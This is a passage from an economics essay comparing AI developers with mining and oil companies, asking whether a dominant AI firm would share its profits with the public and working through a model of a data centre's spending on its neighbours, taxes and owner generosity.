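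Unlike ore, AI doesn't run out. In *Guest Post*, the philosophy student Nikhil Dominic compares AI that could replace people at almost any task to an "eternal oil fountain". An endless income could support a permanent payment, which a mine with 20 years of ore can't do. But it also makes sharing less necessary for those in charge. The prospect of running out gives oil states a reason to educate people for other industries, and Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that pressure.

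Some critics think this comparison overstates how much rent AI developers can collect. A company can leave oil in the ground and sell it later, but an AI model loses value as soon as a rival releases a better one. The developer must keep spending on the next model or fall behind, so it may never be able to stop investing and collect rent. This objection is strong while several developers are close together, since competition would benefit customers but leave developers with less to give away. It no longer applies if one developer gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up, which is the case where sharing matters most.

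The scarcity of AI researchers gives developers a reason to share their profits, at least for now. Suppose 1,000 researchers would each accept $500,000 a year less to work for a developer that had promised to share its profits. The promise would save the developer $500 million a year in pay. Mines have no comparable workers, though the Copperbelt companies did spend most on the skilled miners they found hardest to attract, giving them better houses. Researchers may likewise ask for higher pay and free meals before they ask for payments to strangers.

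A developer's home government has far more power over it than any town does. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the American chipmaker Nvidia lost sales there. The government could restrict sales of AI models in a similar way, and with that power it could presumably demand money from developers too.

The government might not share that money. It might prefer cheaper AI for its army or a faster lead over its rivals. Dorrell also warns that a government that relied on a few technology companies for its revenue could become more responsive to them than to voters. This leverage mostly helps the citizens of one or two countries, because a government in southern Africa can order a mine to stop digging but can't stop the sale of an American model in America.

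The last difference concerns the owners. Several critics of the intelligence curse argument say that powerful people have at least a little goodwill, and that a little may be enough if AI makes help very cheap. If $1,000 a year could keep a person in comfort, supporting ten million people would cost $10 billion a year, or about 0.3% of a $3 trillion profit.

Drago has answered a similar point by citing the American child tax credit. Congress expanded it in 2021, lifting 3.7 million children out of poverty, and then let the expansion lapse, although the United States could have afforded to continue it. But his example concerns legislators, who have to agree with one another, while a founder who controls a fortune can act alone.

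Mining and oil firms' record is least useful for predicting private giving, because hired managers run most large mining companies and have to justify their spending to shareholders. AI has already produced very large charitable holdings, but the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would cover only a one-time payment of about $20 to each person alive. Dominic argues that private giving can't replace a state that can build railways and other infrastructure, and would prefer that a public fund own part of the industry.

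### The spending model for a data centre

The earlier model of a mine's community spending can show how some of these differences work at a single site. Take a campus with 200 permanent workers where a lost week costs $40 million. That is roughly what investors would forgo each week on a $21 billion campus if they could earn 10% a year elsewhere. As before, the neighbours could stop work for four weeks a year if the company spent nothing. The formula gives

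s = 10 × ln[(4 × 40 + 0.002 × 200) ÷ 10] = 10 × ln(16.04) ≈ 27.8

The company spends about $27.8 million a year for the campus, compared with $22.0 million for a mine with 5,000 workers and a cost of $20 million a week. It spends more even though the campus employs only 4% as many people, because the number of workers has little effect on spending. If the campus needed no workers, the company would spend only about $25,000 less.

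Everything therefore depends on whether the neighbours can cause a stoppage. The table changes that assumption and keeps the 200 workers.

| What the neighbours can do | Yearly spending |
|---|---|
| Stop the campus for four weeks, at $40m a week | $27.8m |
| Stop it for four weeks, but the company moves three-quarters of the work elsewhere | $14.0m |
| Stop it for one day | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 |

The company spends nothing unless its neighbours could shut the campus for at least 1.7 days a year. Before construction, a town that can refuse a permit may be able to delay the project for much longer. Once the campus is running, its neighbours are probably closer to the bottom of the table, because a crowd blocking the road doesn't stop data from leaving by cable.

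The sums are also small beside the profits that a dominant developer might make, and they go only to people who live near a campus. Suppose the developer earns $3 trillion a year from 100 such campuses. At $27.8 million each, it would spend $2.8 billion, or 0.09% of its profit. A lost week might cost such a profitable company more. If each campus earned an equal share of the profit, a lost week would cost about $577 million, and total community spending would rise to only $5.4 billion. Under the slower curve, where extra spending stays effective for longer, the total would be about $14 billion, or 0.5% of profit.

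The formula assumes that every extra dollar reduces stoppages, but Cordella and Onder's work suggests that a small offer can make conflict more likely. If that were also true near data centres, a company might do better to offer either a large amount or nothing.

### Taxes and generosity

The model covers only payments a company makes for its own advantage. A zero in the table means the company has no selfish reason to pay, but it could still pay for other reasons.

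Taxes work differently because the company doesn't choose them. A 21% tax on profit wouldn't change the $27.8 million if the company could deduct its community spending, because the tax would reduce the cost of that spending and the savings from it by the same proportion. The government would collect the tax even from a campus that nobody could blockade. The government could also change the model's inputs, for instance by giving residents the right to challenge a campus in court.

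Generosity means spending more than would maximize profit. If the owners value a dollar in their neighbours' hands at 10 cents of their own, each dollar given feels like a cost of 90 cents, and spending at the campus rises from $27.8 million to $28.8 million. With no threat of stoppage, they would still give nothing unless they valued the neighbours' dollar at 96 cents or more.

That standard is hard to meet for a manager who answers to shareholders. It may be easy for a founder with $100 billion, who would hardly notice losing another million and might care a great deal about what the money could do for someone else.
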